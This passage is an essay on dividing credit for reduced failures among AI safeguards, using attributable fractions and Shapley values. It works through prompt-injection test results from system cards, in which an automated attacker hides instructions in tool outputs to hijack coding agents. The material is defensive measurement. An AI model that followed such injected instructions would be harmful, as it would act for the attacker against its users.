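Epidemiologists use the same procedure to divide up a disease. Eide and Gefeller introduced sequential attributable fractions in 1995, and Ferguson and O’Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, give the current definition. Let $PAF_S$ be the share of cases that would disappear if every risk factor in the set $S$ were absent from the population. The sequential fraction for a further factor $j$ is

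$$PAF_{j\mid S}=PAF_{S\cup\{j\}}-PAF_S.$$

Mason and Tu recount Eide and Gefeller's example of chronic cough. Smoking alone accounted for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2%, so dust, counted second, gets the remaining 10.0%. As far as these two numbers show, removing dust alone could prevent far more than 10.0% of cases, because anyone whose cough needed both smoke and dust counts toward smoking.

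Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, show how much the order of removal can change the attributable fractions. They used survey data on 2,217 Americans aged 40 and over, 279 of whom had heart disease, and removed seven risk factors in one order and then in reverse.

| Risk factor | Share of cases, removed from top to bottom | Share of cases, removed from bottom to top |
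|---|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 54.0% | 13.3% |
| Male sex | 10.5% | 6.6% |
| High blood pressure | 11.9% | 15.3% |
| High total cholesterol | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Low HDL ("good") cholesterol | 3.2% | 10.6% |
| Smoking | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| Diabetes | 1.3% | 11.0% |
| Total | 90.3% | 90.3% |

Smoking is the largest factor in one column and the fifth largest in the other. The 3.9% is the number of cases that would disappear if smoking vanished from a population that already had no men, nobody over 60, no high blood pressure and no cholesterol problems, divided by the number of cases in the real population. It is hard to use in practice because no health service will ever face such a population. The two columns show only two of the 5,040 possible orders.

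### When there is a reason for the order

A developer can defend a particular order if the changes were actually made that way. Each credit then records how much a release changed the failure total when it came out, and anyone can check it against the totals measured at the time. The credits don't rank the components by importance, because a safeguard added late had fewer failures left to prevent.

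Planning future repairs is an even better reason to use a fixed order. Ferguson and O'Connell recommend sequential fractions for deciding what to target next after, for example, a successful campaign against smoking. In simulated data modelled on an international stroke study, they estimate that removing diabetes would prevent another 2.3% of the original strokes once smoking and high blood pressure were gone. For a developer who plans to retrain the model and then replace the filter, each credit is the predicted gain from one planned step. If the project stops halfway, the predictions for the completed steps still apply.

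To choose which repair comes first, Eide and Gefeller suggested starting with the factor that has the largest effect by itself. This finds the best single repair, but not always the best pair. Suppose there are 100 failures. Repair B would prevent 50 of them, C would prevent the other 50, and A would prevent 30 from each group, or 60 in total. Starting with A and adding either B or C prevents 80 failures, whereas B and C together prevent all 100.

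Cause and effect can also determine the order. Smoking in pregnancy makes low birth weight more common, and low birth weight raises the risk of intellectual disability. Mason and Tu argue that the cases smoking causes through low birth weight should be attributed to smoking, so smoking should come first and birth weight should get only what is left. Unlike Eide and Gefeller, they report the interaction separately instead of including it in the later factor's share. In one of their invented datasets, the first factor gets 14.3% of cases, the second 29.1% and the interaction 6.6%.

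For this to work, the calculation has to let a change in a cause also change its effects. Ferguson and colleagues point out that an earlier change in diet affects the later credit for blood pressure in two ways, by preventing some strokes and by lowering people's blood pressure. Older calculations allowed only for the prevented strokes. When they included both effects in data on ten risk factors for stroke, the averaged share for physical inactivity rose from 16.5% to 19.5%, because exercise also improves other risk factors. The result depends on their assumed causal diagram, which they call a rough approximation at best.

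A new model in an AI system may force the developer to retune the filter. An attribution that credits the model with everything it caused has to introduce the retuned filter at the same step as the model. Keeping the old filter at that step measures the effect of the model alone.

If components are credited in the order a request passes through them, a filter at the entrance gets credit for every request it blocks, including those the model would have refused anyway. This order is convenient because the logs already record which safeguard stopped each request, but they don't record what would have happened without the filter.

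When safeguards work side by side and neither their history nor a repair plan suggests an order, any order is arbitrary. This matters most when the shares decide who pays. *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention* (Eide, 2008) lists liability law among the uses of attributable fractions, alongside planning prevention. If two companies had exposed the same workers to different dusts, each would want the other's dust counted first, and nothing about the disease would favor either order.

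Order can also matter in regression analysis, where researchers often add explanatory variables one at a time and credit each with the change it makes to an estimate. Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, warns that these credits depend on the sequence whenever the added variables are correlated. A developer who fits a regression to past releases, instead of switching components in tests, can run into this problem even if the components don't interact, because new models and new filters tended to be introduced together.

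### Choosing an order to flatter a component

Anyone who knows how the components interact can choose the order that gives the result they want. Safeguards that stop the same failures get the most credit when counted first, as in the thousand requests, while components that depend on each other get the most credit when counted last. A tobacco company could quote the 3.9% from the heart-disease survey and an anti-smoking campaign could quote the 20.8%, and both could point out that their full set of figures adds up to 90.3%.

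A team can also shift blame by choosing the order, without falsifying any measurements. In the browsing example, a team that wanted its new browsing tool to look harmless would add the web-page check first, so that adding browsing caused few extra failures. The team responsible for the check would prefer to add browsing first, because the tool would then cause many failures and the check would get credit for removing them.

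To detect this, a reader needs measurements from outside the chosen order. The most useful are each component's one-at-a-time effect, which is its credit when it comes first, and its leave-one-out effect, which is its credit when it comes last. If the two are close and the published credit agrees with them, the order probably made little difference. If they are far apart and the published credit is close to the more flattering one, the reader has reason to ask why the component was placed where it was. With three components, these measurements and the two endpoints cover all eight configurations, so the reader can calculate the credits for every order. With more components, they don't cover every configuration, and a component's credit in the middle of an order can fall outside the range between its first and last credits.

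Running the order backwards takes only $d-1$ new measurements because the endpoints stay the same, and it was enough to expose the problem in the heart-disease data. A reader who has only the one-at-a-time effects can subtract their sum from the total change. By Biewen's result, any remainder beyond measurement error proves that the order matters. A remainder of zero shows that the order doesn't matter when there are two components, but with three or more, positive and negative interactions can cancel, so the order may still matter.

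Developers can make such checks easier by publishing the intermediate totals as well as the credits, and by fixing the order and giving a reason for it before they see any results.

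## Averaging over all orders: the Shapley value

A developer who has no reason to prefer one order over another can average each component's credit over all orders, which gives the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide what a group of players earns by cooperating. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

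The two safeguards in the thousand-request example can be ordered in only two ways. The model prevents 800 failures when it comes first and 80 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 440. The filter prevents 900 when it comes first and 180 when it comes second, so its value is 540. The two values add up to the 980 failures that the safeguards prevent together.

With more components, the developer doesn't have to go through every order, because a component's credit depends only on which components came before it. Let $u(S)$ be the number of failures that the components in the set $S$ prevent when all the others are in their reference states. (Here $S$ contains the components that are in place, not the replaced ones.) Component $i$ comes directly after the members of $S$ in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ orders, since the members of $S$ can arrive in any order before it and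 the rest in any order after it. The average is therefore

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[\,u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\,\bigr].$$

Suppose the developer adds a third safeguard, a check on finished answers that misses half of the harmful ones, independently of the other two safeguards. The check's Shapley value combines four marginal contributions.

| Already in place | Failures before the check | Failures after the check | Prevented | Weight |
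|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1/3 |
| Trained model | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1/6 |
| Filter | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1/6 |
| Both | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 195. The model's value falls to 360 and the filter's to 435, and the three add up to 990. The check gets credit for preventing 195 failures, even though adding it to the existing system prevents only 10. About 85% of its credit comes from the configuration with no other protection, which the developer would probably never release. Someone deciding whether the check is worth its cost should look at the 10, and perhaps the 50 and the 100 if another safeguard might break down.

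### Why the remaining failures split evenly

To attribute the 20 failures that get past both original safeguards, the developer starts from perfect components and swaps in the real ones one at a time. Whichever real component is added second is assigned all 20 failures, so each component averages 10 over the two orders. The model therefore gets 50% of the blame for the remaining failures, compared with 45% of the credit for prevention.

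Adding safeguards in one case and taking away perfection in the other might seem to explain the difference, but direction doesn't matter. Feldman notes that a game and its "dual", which counts what is lost when components leave the full system, have the same Shapley value. Removing the trained model from the full system adds 80 failures if it goes first and 800 if it goes last, which again averages 440. What matters is the reference state, as a formula in Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, makes clear. If a total is the product of two variables that change from $r_1,r_2$ to $s_1,s_2$, the first variable's share of the change is

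$$z_1=(s_1-r_1)\,\frac{r_2+s_2}{2}.$$

Here the variables are the fractions of requests that get past each component. Without protection, both start at 1, and they fall to 0.2 for the model and 0.1 for the filter. The model's fraction falls by 0.8, and the filter's averages 0.55 between its start and end, so the model's share of the prevented failures is 0.8 × 0.55 × 1,000, or 440. If the starting point is instead perfect components, both fractions start at 0. The model's share of the remaining failures is then 0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000, or 10, and the filter's is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000, also 10.

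When the baseline for each of two components is a perfect version of it, the Shapley value always splits the failures equally between them. This holds even if the model lets through half the requests and the filter one in a thousand, so the split gives no information about which component is weaker.

Sun and Sundararajan warn against getting from one answer to the other by subtraction, because it treats the system as if it had passed through the perfect state on the way. Measured from perfection, the 1,000 failures of the unprotected system split into 500 and 500, and the remaining 20 into 10 and 10, so subtraction would credit each component with preventing 490. If the developer trains the model while the filter stays on, failures fall from 100 to 20. Subtraction then credits each component with preventing 50 minus 10, or 40, failures, even though the filter did not change.

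### Four axioms

Shapley arrived at the value by listing properties that a fair division should have. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives four, which for failure counts amount to the following:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the number of failures that the whole system prevents.
- Symmetry: two components get equal credit if adding either one to any configuration of the others prevents the same number of failures.
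- Null player: a component gets no credit if switching it on never changes the total, whatever the others are doing.
- Additivity: when the developer adds up the counts from two tests, each component's credit is the sum of its credits for the two tests.

Symmetry and the null-player axiom apply to what components do, which can be quite different from how large they look. In one of Serrano's examples, a parliament needs 51 of 100 votes to pass a law, and its parties have 46, 46, 5, 1, 1 and 1 seats. Any two of the three largest parties have a majority, so each has a Shapley value of a third. The single-seat parties never change the result, so their Shapley values are zero. The same would be true of six classifiers that voted with these weights on whether to block a request, and a developer could delete the three with the smallest weights without changing any decision.

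Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Sequential attribution in a fixed order violates symmetry. One-at-a-time attribution violates efficiency, and dividing the total equally among all the components violates the null-player axiom. Dividing it in proportion to what each component prevents by itself violates additivity.

### The proof through dividends

To see why only one rule is left, break the total into the amounts that each group of components produces jointly. Game theorists call these amounts dividends. The dividend of a group $T$ is what the group prevents, minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it:

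$$\Delta(T)=u(T)-\sum_{R\subsetneq T}\Delta(R).$$

The model's dividend is 800 and the filter's is 900. The pair's dividend is 980 − 800 − 900 = −720, which is the interaction from the original example.

We can treat the three dividends as the results of three imaginary tests. In the test worth 800, only the model makes a difference, so the filter is a null player and the model gets all 800. For the same reason, the filter gets all 900 in the second test. In the third, neither component has any effect alone, but the two together add 720 failures. They are interchangeable in that test, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets −360. By additivity, the developer must then add up each component's shares from the three tests.

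| Imaginary test | Model | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 800 | 0 |
| Filter alone | 0 | 900 |
| Both together | −360 | −360 |
| Total | 440 | 540 |

The same steps work for any number of components, because every possible set of totals is a sum of dividends. A rule that satisfies the axioms has to divide each dividend equally among the members of its group:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\Delta(T)}{|T|}.$$

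This proves that at most one such rule exists. The average over all orders is that rule, because it satisfies the axioms: the credits add up in every order, a null player gets zero in every order, and averaging gives interchangeable components the same amount.

In the proof, the 800, the 900 and the −720 come from the developer's tests, but the equal split of the −720 comes from the symmetry axiom, and no test result could contradict it.

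### A different route to the same value

Serrano considers additivity the least normative of the four axioms, since its main purpose is to keep the calculation simple. In *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, Young (1985) derived the Shapley value without it, replacing additivity and the null-player axiom with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that if a system changes so that a component's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every configuration, the component's credit must not fall. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property.

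Monotonicity matters when several teams work on one system. Suppose the filter gets worse and no longer stops the 180 requests that only it used to stop. The model still prevents 800 failures alone and 80 when added after the filter, so its Shapley value stays at 440. Under a rule that divides the total in proportion to what each safeguard prevents alone, the model's credit would fall from 461 to 421, and the model team would lose credit because of another team's mistake.

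Roger Myerson found another property that singles out the Shapley value, which Feldman describes as balanced contributions. For any two components, the presence of each changes the other's credit by the same amount. The model gets credit for 800 failures without the filter and 440 with it, a drop of 360. The filter's credit also drops by 360, from 900 without the model to 540 with it.

### What changes when the tests change

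When the total is a count of separate tests, additivity lets the developer divide the credit for each prevented failure individually and add up the results. In the earlier grouping of the thousand requests, a safeguard gets full credit for a request that only it would stop, and each gets half the credit for a request that either would stop. The model therefore gets 80 plus half of 720, which is 440, and the filter gets 180 plus 360, which is 540. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use the same property to average explanations of a machine-learning model's individual predictions into an account of its overall accuracy.

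The shares therefore depend on the mix of tests. Suppose the 180 requests that only the filter stops are all role-play prompts, and the developer adds 180 more like them. The model's credit is still 440, but the filter's rises to 720, so the model's share of the total falls from 45% to 38% even though neither component has changed. A published percentage depends on both the safeguards and the test set, and two developers with identical systems could report quite different percentages if their tests differed.

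A changing mix can even reverse the sign of a credit if the developer combines the data too early. Sun and Sundararajan illustrate this with an advertiser whose cost per click doubles for both kinds of ads, from $1 to $2 for search ads and from 1 cent to 2 cents for ads on other websites. Clicks on the cheaper ads grow from 100 to 10,000, while search clicks stay at 100. Total spending rises by $299, but the average cost per click falls from about 50 cents to 4 cents. By their formula, an analyst who uses the average attributes −$2,397 of the rise to the cost per click, while one who calculates the attribution for each kind of ad and adds the results gets +$150.50.

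The same thing can happen in safety tests. If a filter gets worse on every category of request while the developer adds thousands of easy requests, the overall failure rate can fall, making the filter look better. To avoid this, the developer should attribute the change within each category before adding up the results, and report any change in the mix of requests separately.

### Changing all the components together

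The Shapley value averages over routes on which one component changes completely before the next one starts. A developer could instead change all of them gradually and at the same pace, and credit each with its part of the change at every moment. This is the Aumann-Shapley method. It grew out of work by Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, who extended the value to games in which no single player matters much, as in a large market. For a function $f$ whose variables move from $r$ to $s$, the credit of variable $i$ is

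$$z_i=(s_i-r_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r+t(s-r)\bigr)\,dt.$$

In the thousand-request example, the fraction that gets past the filter falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, averaging 0.55. The model's fraction falls by 0.8, so its share is again 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.55 = 440. The filter's fraction falls by 0.9 while the model's averages 0.6, so the filter's share is 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 540.

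The methods agree because the failure total is multilinear, meaning that it changes in a straight line with each variable when the others stay fixed. The average of a straight line over the route is the average of its two endpoints, and with two components the endpoints correspond to the two orders. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the methods agree for all multilinear functions, all sums of single-variable functions, and combinations of these, but for no other functions. The failure rate of independent layers is the product of the fractions that get past each layer, so it is always multilinear. With three or more layers, the average along the route still matches the subset formula.

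Guillermo Owen showed that this connection holds for any set of on/off components, even if they interact in complicated ways. Every such set has a multilinear function, which can be constructed by switching each component on at random with some probability and calculating the expected total. Applying the Aumann-Shapley method to this function, with all the probabilities rising together from 0 to 1, gives the Shapley value, so a developer learns nothing extra from intermediate settings when the components are on/off.

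The Aumann-Shapley method and the Shapley value can give different results if the developer measures components on another scale. For example, the developer could measure each safeguard by how many times it halves the failures, which is about 2.3 for the model and 3.3 for the filter. If both numbers grow at a steady pace from zero, the Aumann-Shapley method gives the model 403 of the 980 prevented failures and the filter 577. Its result depends on the path between the endpoints, which has changed even though the endpoints haven't. The Shapley value stays at 440 and 540 because it uses only the totals with each component fully on or fully off. This makes it the safer choice for settings such as a filter's threshold, where the scale is usually arbitrary.

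### Factors instead of counts

Those 403 and 577 failures are in the same proportion as the numbers of halvings, which suggests a simpler approach for layers that multiply. The model cuts failures to a fifth and the filter cuts them to a tenth, so together they cut them to a fiftieth. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log 50=\log 5+\log 10.$$

The model's contribution is $\log 5$ whether it comes first or second, and the filter's is always $\log 10$. Because the two don't interact on this scale, each one's Shapley value equals its contribution in either order. The model accounts for 41% of the reduction on this scale and the filter for 59%.

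These contributions correctly predict the effect of removing a safeguard, whereas 440 and 540 do not. Failures rise tenfold without the filter and fivefold without the trained model. For independent layers, the logarithmic scale therefore faithfully attributes the failure total, as long as the developer reads the contributions as factors. If the developer converts them back into shares of 980 failures, they no longer correctly predict the effect of removing a safeguard.

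Real layers are rarely quite independent, but on this scale the order can still matter much less than it does for counts. For OpenAI's 685 rule-breaking images, the image check divides the number that get through by 7.9 if it comes first and by 5.8 if it comes second. The prompt check divides it by 4.4 if first and 3.2 if second, whereas its credit in counts varies almost ninefold.

Logarithms also have drawbacks. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a perfect component can't serve as the reference state, and the calculation fails for any configuration with no recorded failures. Attributions also no longer add up across tests. If a filter reduces one category of failures from 100 to 10 and another from 100 to 90, it cuts them by factors of 10 and 1.1, but it cuts the combined total only by a factor of 2. Finally, a safeguard that reduces failures from 1,000 to 100 protects far more people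 than one that reduces them from 10 to 1, but both get the same credit on a logarithmic scale.

### The objection to symmetry

Even if developers stay with counts, the equal division of interactions can still be challenged. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry can hide known causal relationships. They study predictions by machine-learning models, where the players are input features such as a person's age or education. If one feature completely determines another, the two contain the same information and symmetry gives them equal credit. Someone who knows which feature is the cause may want to give it all the credit.

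Asymmetric Shapley values replace the equal weights on the orders with any weights that add up to 1. They still satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom. The analyst can emphasize root causes by using only orders in which causes come before their effects, or immediate causes by using only orders in which effects come first. If the causal knowledge leaves only one order, the result is sequential attribution.

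Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. To calculate asymmetric Shapley values, they used only the orders that placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which included education and marital status. About one in every 495 possible orders does this. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, at about 3% of the model's accuracy, because it helps predict later features such as occupation and working hours. Both calculations used the same network and data, so the difference came entirely from how the researchers divided the credit.

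In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) reply that causal knowledge belongs in the totals, not the weights. They calculate each $u(S)$ as the model's average prediction after someone sets the features in $S$ to their values and the other features respond. They average over all orders as usual, which preserves symmetry.

They use bike rentals as an example. The season affects the temperature, and the prediction depends only on the temperature. Suppose the model predicts 100 fewer rentals for every degree below the yearly average. Winter days are normally 10 degrees below that average, but today, a winter day, is only 6 degrees below it, so the model predicts 600 fewer rentals than average.

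| Method | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value that ignores the causal link | 0 | −600 |
| Causal Shapley value | −500 | −100 |
| Causal value with the season always first | −1,000 | +400 |

Many people would describe the example as the last row does, as a mild day in a bad season. Heskes and colleagues accept that either of the last two rows may be preferable, depending on the context. They cite one theory that people judge causes by sampling different scenarios, which fits the average, and another that people mostly credit the root cause when events follow one another in time. So the division can remain a matter of choice even when people agree on every causal fact in the example.

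Dropping symmetry also requires the analyst to be right about the direction of causal links, even links that may have no effect. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, with all combinations equally likely. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. Adding a causal link of strength zero from the first input to the second doesn't change the data, but it changes the asymmetric values to 0 for the first input and 1/2 for the second, because the output is determined only once the second input is known.

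### Symmetry for components that a developer can switch

Much of this dispute concerns features that nobody can change separately. A developer can usually combine either version of a model with either version of a filter, so switching components in a test is already the kind of intervention that causal Shapley values are meant to imitate. According to Heskes and colleagues, Janzing and colleagues argue similarly that the ordinary Shapley value is enough to explain a prediction algorithm itself, because a person can set the algorithm's inputs independently, however the real features are related.

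The objection is therefore weaker here than it first appears. The developer already knows what happens in every configuration to the 720 requests that either safeguard would stop, and no further causal fact would assign 500 of them to the model. Symmetry is a convention for dividing these requests, and it decides only what causal knowledge leaves open.

Causal order matters more when one change forces another, as when a new model requires a retuned filter. But when defining the configurations, before any averaging, the developer can decide whether the filter changes with the model.

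Estimating the totals from past releases brings back the original difficulty. Heskes and colleagues show that when two features merely share a common cause, a method based on observed correlations credits a feature that has no effect on the prediction. If a new system prompt always shipped with a new filter, such a method could give the prompt half the filter's credit even if the prompt did nothing. Software such as *shapr* (2025) can calculate asymmetric and causal values for prediction models, but the user must supply the causal order and, for causal values, specify which groups of features have a hidden common cause.

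Symmetry causes a more practical problem when someone changes the list of components. Suppose a developer installs an identical second copy of the filter, which stops nothing new. The two copies split the credit for the 180 requests that only the filter stopped, and they share credit for the 720 that both the model and the filter stopped equally with the model. The model's credit falls from 440 to 320, while each copy gets 330, so the filter team's total rises from 540 to 660 even though the system is no safer. Feldman raises the same concern about dividing costs, noting that the Shapley value is relatively vulnerable to strategic choices about what counts as a separate cost center.

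The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, prevents this by grouping related components. It averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. With the two copies in one group, the model keeps its 440 and each copy gets 270. The developer still has to decide which components belong together, but can do so before seeing the results and publish the grouping.

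Roger Myerson's value, also from 1977, applies to components that can act together only if something connects them. Suppose one agent can read confidential files and another can send email, but they can exchange messages only through an orchestrator. If 30 tests end in a leak, an analyst who considered only the reader and the sender would attribute 15 to each. Myerson's method counts a group's joint effect only if its members can reach each other, so the leak requires all three agents and each gets 10. A developer who measures real configurations gets the same result from the ordinary Shapley value, because the team leaks nothing without the orchestrator.

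Feldman's alternative, the proportional method, sets the weights from the measurements. It gives more weight to orders that end with a component that prevents few failures in that position. Since the model prevents 80 failures when it comes last and the filter prevents 180, the order that puts the model last gets 69% of the weight, and the credits become 302 for the model and 678 for the filter. If exactly one safeguard prevents nothing when it comes last, this method gives it no credit. That is useful to a developer looking for components to cut, but a backup filter would also get zero, even though it would prevent failures if the main filter stopped working.

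## A worked example with published safety-test results

The example of the thousand requests uses invented numbers, chosen for convenience. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a language model released in July, gives real failure rates that allow the same calculation. In September Anthropic published another card, for its models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with enough figures to divide a failure total among three components.

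Both cards cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a malicious instruction in material that an agent reads during a task. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction. In the main test, the agent works on coding tasks in 40 scenarios. Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, makes 200 attempts in each. The failure rate here is the attack success rate, the share of those 8,000 attempts that succeed.

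The test favors the attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic notes that real attackers seldom know the system they face and risk detection if they try repeatedly. The rates are therefore better for comparing configurations than for predicting how often attacks on users will succeed.

The safeguard in the coding test is a set of probes that inspect what the agent's tools return before the model acts on it. The probes flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic ran each model with and without the probes, so the model and the probes can serve as separate components.

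Newer Claude models have come out since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November. The older tables are still a good example because they cover every combination of the components.

### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

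The July card compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. These are the coding results with thinking on, meaning the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Model | Probes | Attack success rate | Successes in 8,000 attempts (approx.) | Scenarios with any success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | off | 7.03% | 562 | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | on | 2.09% | 167 | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | off | 0.56% | 45 | 13 of 40 |
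| Opus 5 | on | 0.18% | 14 | 4 of 40 |

The reference system uses the previous version of the model and no probes. Switching to the new version and adding the probes lowers the failure rate by 6.85 percentage points in total, divided between the two components as follows.

| Credit in percentage points | Model changed first | Probes added first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 6.47 | 1.91 | 4.19 |
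| Probes | 0.38 | 4.94 | 2.66 |
| Total | 6.85 | 6.85 | 6.85 |

The new model gets 94% of the credit when it is added first and 28% when the probes are added first. If a product already ran the probes with Opus 4.8, its users gained 1.91 points from the upgrade, as shown in the column with the probes first. The Shapley value of 4.19 is more than twice that because it averages this gain with the larger gain from changing models without probes.

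The Shapley values also don't predict the effect of undoing one of the changes. Switching the probes off in the finished system raises the rate by 0.38 points, not 2.66, and going back to the old model raises it by 1.91, not 4.19.

The probes' effect varies much less between the two models as a ratio than in percentage points. The probes cut the attack success rate to 30% of its level without them for Opus 4.8 and to 32% for Opus 5. If the figure had been exactly 30% for both, Opus 5 with probes would have had 13 successful attacks instead of 14. The new model and the probes therefore behave almost exactly like independent layers here, and the order affects the split in percentage points only because the layers' effects multiply. On a logarithmic scale, the new model gets 69% of the credit if it comes first and 67% if it comes second, for an average of 68%, compared with 61% in percentage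 points.

The shares also depend on how failures are counted. Suppose the developer counts scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The count falls from 23 to 4, and the new model accounts for 10 of the 19 if it comes first and 11 if it comes second, or 55% on average. The interaction is now slightly positive, whereas in points it was strongly negative. The probes clear only 8 of the old model's 23 scenarios, because a scenario in which 50 attempts succeed still counts as a failure after the probes stop 49 of them. With the new model, far fewer attempts succeed even without the probes, and the probes clear 9 of 13 scenarios.

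The shares of 68%, 61% and 55% all come from the same four test runs. A developer should count scenarios if worried about an attacker who can keep trying, and attempts if worried about many attackers who each try once.

### Fourteen attempts

The finished system's failure rate of 0.18% corresponds to about 14 successful attempts. If the attempts were independent, a count of 14 would be compatible with a long-run average of about 8 to 23, or 0.10% to 0.29%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 200 attempts in a scenario have a lot in common and all 14 successes came from four scenarios. Error bars calculated by scenario account for this.

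This noise hardly affects the division of the 6.85 points. The new model's Shapley value stays at about 61% of the total whether the last rate is 0.10% or 0.29%, because the old model's large failure rates dominate the calculation. The effect of the probes in the finished system is much less certain, and could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.46 points even if the 0.56% were exact. That effect would help someone decide whether to keep the probes, whereas the share that looks most stable depends mainly on a model the developer has already replaced.

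Small counts can make a safeguard look harmful. In a separate test, the agent operates a computer through its graphical interface in 14 scenarios, again with 200 attempts each. In one pair of runs with Opus 5, the attack success rate was 0.39% without probes and 0.43% with them. Anthropic points out that this difference is one success in 2,800 attempts and can't be distinguished from noise. In the coding test with another model, Mythos 5, at least one attack succeeded in 8 scenarios without probes and in 11 with them, even though the share of successful attempts fell slightly. Counting scenarios would have given the probes a credit of −3.

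### Three changes and six orders

Anthropic's September card makes it possible to treat thinking as a third component. The starting configuration is Opus 5 without thinking or probes, and the final one is Sonnet 5, a slightly earlier Claude model, with both. All eight configurations appear in one table of the card, so the comparison doesn't mix results from different publications.

| Thinking | Probes | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
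|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 3.61% | 0.15% |
| on | off | 2.68% | 0.30% |
| off | on | 0.42% | 0.20% |
| on | on | 0.39% | 0.09% |

The failure rate falls by 3.52 points, which the six orders divide as follows.

| Order of changes | Model | Thinking | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, thinking, probes | 3.46 | −0.15 | 0.21 |
| Model, probes, thinking | 3.46 | 0.11 | −0.05 |
| Thinking, model, probes | 2.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
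| Thinking, probes, model | 0.30 | 0.93 | 2.29 |
| Probes, model, thinking | 0.22 | 0.11 | 3.19 |
| Probes, thinking, model | 0.30 | 0.03 | 3.19 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.69 | 0.33 | 1.51 |

The change of model accounts for 98% of the fall if it comes first and 6% if it comes directly after the probes. Noise can't explain most of this range, since about 289 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 alone and only about 12 against Sonnet 5 alone. The probes' credit varies almost as much. Either the change of model or the probes can remove most of the original failures, so whichever comes first gets most of the credit.

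The model's credit is smallest, at 0.22, when it changes second rather than last. Its one-at-a-time effect of 3.46 and leave-one-out effect of 0.30 therefore do not include the minimum. But the gap between 0.22 and 0.30 is only about six attempts, so another run could easily eliminate it.

The negative credits are also weak evidence. The −0.05 for the probes comes from 16 successes instead of 12, and the −0.15 for thinking comes from 24 instead of 12. The increase with thinking could be real, but it is risky to conclude from a dozen extra successes that thinking makes Sonnet 5 easier to attack.

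Taking logarithms doesn't remove the dependence on order this time. Switching to Sonnet 5 divides the failure rate by 24 if it comes first, but by only 2.1 if it comes directly after the probes. The probes cut Opus 5's rate to 12–15% of its former value, but their effect on Sonnet 5 is hard to estimate because so few attacks on it succeed.

### The same components against a stronger attacker

Gray Swan also trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers this version a stress test rather than a realistic threat, but plans to use it as the main coding benchmark. It succeeds often enough that small counts are no longer a problem.

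| Thinking | Probes | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 84.94% | 40.30% |
| on | off | 90.93% | 19.47% |
| off | on | 17.00% | 37.51% |
| on | on | 18.21% | 15.76% |

The same three changes now lower the failure rate by 69.18 points. The Shapley values are 24.19 for the model, 8.52 for thinking and 36.47 for the probes.

| Share of the total fall | Original attacker | Stronger attacker |
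|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 35% |
| Thinking | 9% | 12% |
| Probes | 43% | 53% |

The probes now have a larger percentage than the model, although the components and the 40 scenarios are the same. If a developer tracked these percentages over time, the probes would appear to become more important when the company changed its benchmark.

The averages also don't show that the model's credit changes sign depending on the order of the changes. Its credit is 71.46 points if it changes after thinking but before the probes, and −20.51 points if it changes after the probes but before thinking, because the rate then rises from 17.00% to 37.51%. Successful attempts increase from about 1,360 to about 3,000, and both configurations have successes in all 40 scenarios, so neither noise nor a few odd scenarios can explain the increase.

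The cause is that the probes help Opus 5 much more than Sonnet 5. They cut Opus 5's failure rate to a fifth of its former value, with or without thinking. Sonnet 5's rate falls only to 81% of its former value with thinking and 93% without it. Anthropic writes that the probes reduce success rates "substantially across models", which is a generous description of Sonnet 5's results, and doesn't discuss why they help that model so little.

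So the multiplication that worked well for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in July fails for this pair. A developer running Opus 5 with probes and with thinking off might switch to Sonnet 5 because its failure rate is less than half Opus 5's when neither has probes. The switch would more than double the developer's failures. The positive Shapley value of 24.19 for the switch would not show this increase. The developer would need the rate for Sonnet 5 with probes, which is in the table.

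### Runs with the wrong label

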